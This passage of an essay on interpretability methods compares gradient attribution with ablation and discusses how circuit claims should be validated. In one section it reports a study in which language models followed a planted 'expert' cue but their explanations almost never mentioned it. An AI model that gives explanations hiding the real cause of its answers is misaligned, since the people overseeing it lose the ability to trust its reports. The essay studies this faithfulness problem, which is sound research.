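for every component, however much damage its removal would do. Gradient times activation therefore can't predict the effect of zero ablation on the average training loss of a fully trained network. The same holds for mean ablation if the component has a bias, because training has also adjusted its average output. McCann's small networks have no biases, so part of their estimates could survive. The argument doesn't apply to the difference between two answers' scores on chosen prompts, because training doesn't minimise that difference, which may be one reason attribution patching has worked better in circuit research.

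McCann also ran a test that could fail, using the effects in one network to predict those in others after aligning the networks' internal coordinates. The correlations were between 0.52 and 0.69, well below the 0.99 threshold. They are better evidence of whether the account of one network applies to another than the near-perfect scores within each network are.

### What a local gradient adds

An ordinary gradient uses only the slope at the component's actual value, so it can disagree with the ablation. If the two agree, the slope at that value equals the average slope between it and the ablated value. A partial ablation would then probably have a proportional effect. An exception is $y = a + \sin^2(\pi a)$ at $a = 1$, where gradient times activation is 1 and zeroing $a$ lowers $y$ by 1, but halving $a$ raises $y$ from 1 to 1.5. One extra run with the component at half strength would reveal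 this.

Agreement also makes it somewhat less likely that the ablation effect comes only from pushing the network into an unfamiliar state, because the gradient describes small changes from the network's ordinary state. But agreement doesn't rule this out. In the earlier network that squares its input, the gradient predicted a drop of 2 and zeroing caused a drop of 1, which was entirely an artefact of the replacement value. A rank correlation could still count these two results as agreeing.

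Correlations across components can also be high because the change in activation, $\delta$, affects both the gradient estimate, $g \cdot \delta$, and the measured effect of ablation. If some components change a hundred times more than others, both methods may rank those components highly even if $g$ poorly predicts the effect per unit of change. Ranking components by the size of $\delta$ alone and comparing that ranking with the ablation results would show how much of the agreement depends on the gradient.

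However well the numbers match, a badly chosen prompt, metric or replacement value remains invisible, because both methods share it.

### What disagreement diagnoses

Disagreement is often more useful than agreement, because its possible causes call for different follow-up experiments. The replacement value is worth checking first, since the researcher can recompute the score for the intended replacement without running more ablations.

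If that doesn't resolve the disagreement, three more tests may explain it. Applying the change in small steps shows whether curvature caused the error. Ablating suspected substitutes together shows whether redundancy hid a component's effect. If a component's direct effect is much larger than its total effect, holding later components at their original outputs shows whether they were compensating.

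### Should ablation have the final word?

Many researchers use gradients to pick out candidate components and ablation to decide whether those components matter. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of mechanistic interpretability by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), proposes standards that score an attribution method by how closely its results match "ground-truth" intervention effects. The argument for relying on ablation is that it runs the altered network, whereas attribution patching only uses gradients to predict the result of that run, so if the two differ, the prediction is wrong.

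Ablating a component measures the effect of one replacement value on the chosen inputs, which isn't enough to determine whether the component matters. For example, if $y = a(1-a)$ and $a = 1$, setting $a$ to zero leaves $y$ unchanged, although small changes in $a$ alter it. On Mueller and colleagues' benchmark, exact patching of single connections also produced worse circuits than its gradient approximation in several settings.

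Barez and colleagues don't rely on single ablations alone. They ask for three measurements and recommend comparing the first two with random sets of the same size:

- Necessity is the share of performance lost when the researcher ablates the components.
- Sufficiency is the share that remains when the researcher ablates everything else.
- Specificity is the effect on the target behaviour divided by the sum of the effects on the target and on control behaviours.

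In Huang's results, removing a selected head from GPT-2 small lowered the score by 0.412 nats on copying and 0.273 on arithmetic. This gives a specificity of $0.412/0.685 = 0.60$, where 0.5 would mean equal effects on both tasks. In DistilGPT2 it is 0.86. The necessity formula fails on the GPT-2 small data. The average log-probability on copying fell from −0.83 to −1.24, which gives a necessity of $1 - 1.24/0.83 = -0.49$, as though removing the head had helped. The formula only makes sense if zero on the metric means no ability and higher values mean better performance.

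### Two methods, two questions

One could instead hold that neither method is the standard for judging the other. A gradient measures how the network responds to small changes around its current state, so it is useful to an engineer concerned with slight sensor noise or a small adjustment to an activation. Ablation shows the effect of setting a component to a specified value, which matters for pruning.

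If gradients and ablation answer different questions, many apparent conflicts between them are resolved, but agreement between them can't corroborate either answer. Attribution patching, however, is meant to estimate the result of a particular patch, so a difference in questions doesn't excuse its wrong estimates for π0.5.

### Corroboration by several tests

A mechanism that passes several tests with different weaknesses seems more believable than one that passes a single test. *Triangulation as an Acceptance Rule for Multilingual Mechanistic Interpretability* (Long, 2025) turns this idea into a rule for accepting circuits in multilingual models. Ablating the circuit must damage the behaviour (necessity), and patching it from a sentence with a different meaning must change the output in the predicted direction (sufficiency). Both effects must hold across languages and writing styles (invariance).

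Suppose the hypothesis is that a circuit makes French translations gender-inclusive when the source sentence requires it. Patching in activations from a sentence that requires inclusive wording should then make the output more inclusive. The output should barely change when activations are patched between English and German sentences with the same meaning, or when the patched components only identify the language. Long scores a circuit by the fraction of interventions that turn out as predicted, and requires a high score in every language. To set the passing score, Long proposes running the same tests on placebo circuits, such as random ones, and choosing a score that few of them reach.

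Agreement between tests is stronger evidence when the tests fail for different reasons. If each of three tests wrongly passes 20% of spurious circuits, only 0.8% will pass all three when the errors are independent, but 20% will when the tests all wrongly pass the same circuits. An ablation and a gradient estimate of that ablation are close to the second case. Testing a circuit on new languages adds more evidence, because it changes the inputs and can expose a circuit that responds only to English spelling.

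*What Would Falsify It?* (Eftekharizadeh, 2026) shows how several favourable results can share a weakness. The experiment tested whether a language model's explanation of its answer gives the real cause of that answer. Each multiple-choice question included a sentence saying that an expert had chosen a particular wrong option. In three models, this cue raised the rate of choosing that option by 64 to 68 percentage points. In three of the four models tested, the explanations mentioned the cue as the reason in at most 1.8% of cases.

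A model could use the cue while writing its explanation without mentioning it, so Eftekharizadeh looked for evidence inside the networks and paired each kind with a control:

| Favourable result | Control |
|---|---|
| A few components account for most of the effect | Other components of the same type, layer and general importance |
| Patching activations from the answer into the explanation changes it | Activations that carry a different cue or no cue |
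| A direction in activation space predicts the cue and affects the explanation | A direction fitted in the same way to scrambled cue labels |

In the main analysis of three models, every kind of evidence looked favourable at some point, but none passed its control. In the strongest case, the fitted direction explained 95% of the variation in the cue, and intervening on it had a larger effect than intervening on a matched random direction. But a direction fitted to scrambled labels reproduced 61% to 76% of that effect, so a random direction alone would have been too weak a control.

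A fourth model passed one test, though the real and control interventions changed its activations by different amounts. Eftekharizadeh treats a failed control as "not established", because the explanation might use the cue through a route the experiment didn't test. The same interpretation fits a component with neither a gradient nor an ablation effect.

### Assumptions and identification

On the strictest view, neither method identifies a mechanism unless the researcher states the assumptions that connect the measurement to the claim. In causal inference, a quantity is identified if the evidence and assumptions leave only one possible answer. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, summarise their argument as "Validation is not identification". A large patching effect shows that the intervention did something. To conclude that a particular circuit produces the behaviour, the researcher must also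 assume that the circuit includes all the relevant routes, that the patch didn't activate a dormant one, and that the metric captures the behaviour. GPT-2 small's backup heads show that the assumption about dormant routes can be false.

Lin and Liu want authors to say whether a claim is causal, list its assumptions by number, test at least one of them, and explain what would change if that assumption failed. They anticipate the objection that an "Identification Assumptions" section would become boilerplate, and reply that reviewers should check that it contains real tests.

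Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, use the computer scientist Judea Pearl's ladder of three kinds of claim. Associations describe what occurs together, interventions describe what happens after a change, and counterfactuals describe what would have happened in the same instance under a different condition. *Position* places ordinary ablations on the second rung and necessity for a particular input on the third, whereas Long treats ablation as a test of necessity.

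The disagreement matters less for neural networks than for people or economies. A researcher can rerun a deterministic network on exactly the same prompt with one component changed, but can't rerun a patient's life without a treatment. Rerunning the network directly answers the counterfactual question of what it would have done if the component had taken a specified replacement value. It doesn't show what the component represents or whether another circuit could explain the behaviour equally well.

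### Two audits of published claims

Both papers support their positions with audits of earlier research. Lin and Liu first selected ten papers, and one person coded their full texts. None had a dedicated section on identification assumptions, although six discussed some assumptions. Lin and Liu judged that none included a test that could falsify those assumptions, though three had a partial sensitivity analysis. Five used a validation result as causal support without separating it from the assumptions, and three did so partly. The other two, which separated the result from the assumptions, were both about how interpretability methods fail.

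Two people then coded 30 papers using only their titles, abstracts, venues, years and research areas. They found no dedicated sections, but this is almost meaningless because abstracts don't contain such sections. Between 19 and 26 papers substituted validation for identification, depending on how Lin and Liu resolved disagreements. The coders' agreement, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.43 on this question and 0.26 on whether the paper disclosed its assumptions. Explicit lists of assumptions are uncommon in the papers Lin and Liu read, but the audits can't establish a precise rate for the field.

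Joshi and colleagues compared the wording of 186 claims in 50 papers with the methods behind them. A claim had a gap if its wording belonged on a higher rung than its method. They placed "this is the circuit" on the third rung and patching on the second, so a paper that used the phrase after patching had a gap of one. Claude Opus 4.5, a language model, made the main annotations under human supervision, and seven models then classified the same claims separately.

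Joshi and colleagues could score 185 claims, and 53.5% of them had a gap, with a 95% interval of about 44% to 63%. The share fell to 47.0% when they did not count gaps that rested only on conventional wording. Gaps were almost as common in abstracts as elsewhere, so lack of space doesn't explain the strong language.

These percentages depend heavily on the annotator. The seven models' estimates for the same claims ranged from 34% to 66%, and agreement about how strong the wording was fell below the standard that Joshi and colleagues had set in advance. The coding also ignored hedges, so "may encode" counted as strongly as "encodes". The result suggests that readers can easily take the field's usual vocabulary to mean more than an ablation establishes. Joshi and colleagues warn against treating it as evidence that the findings are unreliable.

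### Importance is not function

Even when gradients and ablation agree exactly on a component's importance, they don't show what it computes. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) gives an example of a network that adds four numbers. On the input (3, 4, 5, 2), one unit computes $3 + 4 = 7$, another computes $5 + 2 = 7$, and the output is 14. Integrated gradients with a zero baseline assigns 7 to each unit. Since the network is linear, gradient times activation and zero ablation also give 7 for each. None of the three methods shows which numbers each unit adds.

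Geiger and colleagues don't consider this a flaw in integrated gradients, because a single score can't describe a role. They propose interchange interventions, which test a hypothesis about function by patching. Suppose the hypothesis is that the first unit adds the first two numbers. On the input (1, 1, 9, 9), its value would be 2. Inserting that value into the original run should give $2 + 5 + 2 = 9$, and it does. If the unit added the last two numbers instead, the result would be $3 + 4 + 9 + 9 = 25$. A hypothesis that correctly predicts the output for every such pair of inputs has much stronger support than a score of 7 provides. Using this method, Geiger and colleagues found that a language model with 88% accuracy on a difficult logic task partly followed the structure of a hand-written solution.

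Jonas and Kording (2017) made a similar point about lesions in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* They simulated an old microprocessor running three video games and disabled its transistors one at a time. Disabling some transistors stopped only one game. It would be wrong to call one of these a "Donkey Kong transistor", because transistors carry out simple logical operations unrelated to a game's content. Yet with the other two games as controls, such a transistor would get a perfect 1 on the specificity score from Barez and colleagues.

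A circuit that reproduces a network's behaviour may not be the only one that does. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Maniu and colleagues (2025) exhaustively searched small networks for explanations of how they computed logical functions. They found that several circuits could reproduce the same network's behaviour, and that a single circuit could have several interpretations. A researcher who finds one working circuit therefore needs to search for alternatives, or argue that there are none, before calling it "the circuit" rather than "a circuit" for the behaviour.

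### Matching claims to evidence

The evidence a claim needs depends on what the claim would allow someone to predict. The table gives the minimum for each kind.

| Claim | Least evidence |
|---|---|
| This component is worth testing | A gradient score for the relevant metric and replacement value |
| Setting it to this value changes the output on these inputs | The ablation or patch itself |
| It matters more for this task than similar components do | Ablation on new inputs, matched control components, and another task the model can perform |
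| It contributes directly to the output | Its direct effect, measured against a stated baseline |
| The network doesn't need it | Little effect under several replacement values, alone and together with likely substitutes |
| This circuit is enough to produce the behaviour | The behaviour survives when everything outside the circuit takes values that carry no information about the current input |
| This component carries particular information | Patches that change that information alone, with controls that scramble it |
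| This component performs a particular calculation | Interchange interventions whose results match the calculation on many new pairs of inputs |
| This is the only circuit for the behaviour | A search that rules out alternatives within a stated class |
| A controller can learn the task without this signal | Retraining without it, from several random starts |
| This component affects a robot's next command | An open-loop patch on recorded inputs |
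| A robot depends on this component to complete a task | Closed-loop rollouts of the finished controller with and without it, from matched and varied starting conditions |
| Disabling it would make a physical robot fail | Trials on that robot, alternating between conditions, with a record of every time a safety limit takes effect |
| The same mechanism exists in other networks, or in a fly | Tests on those networks, or on flies |
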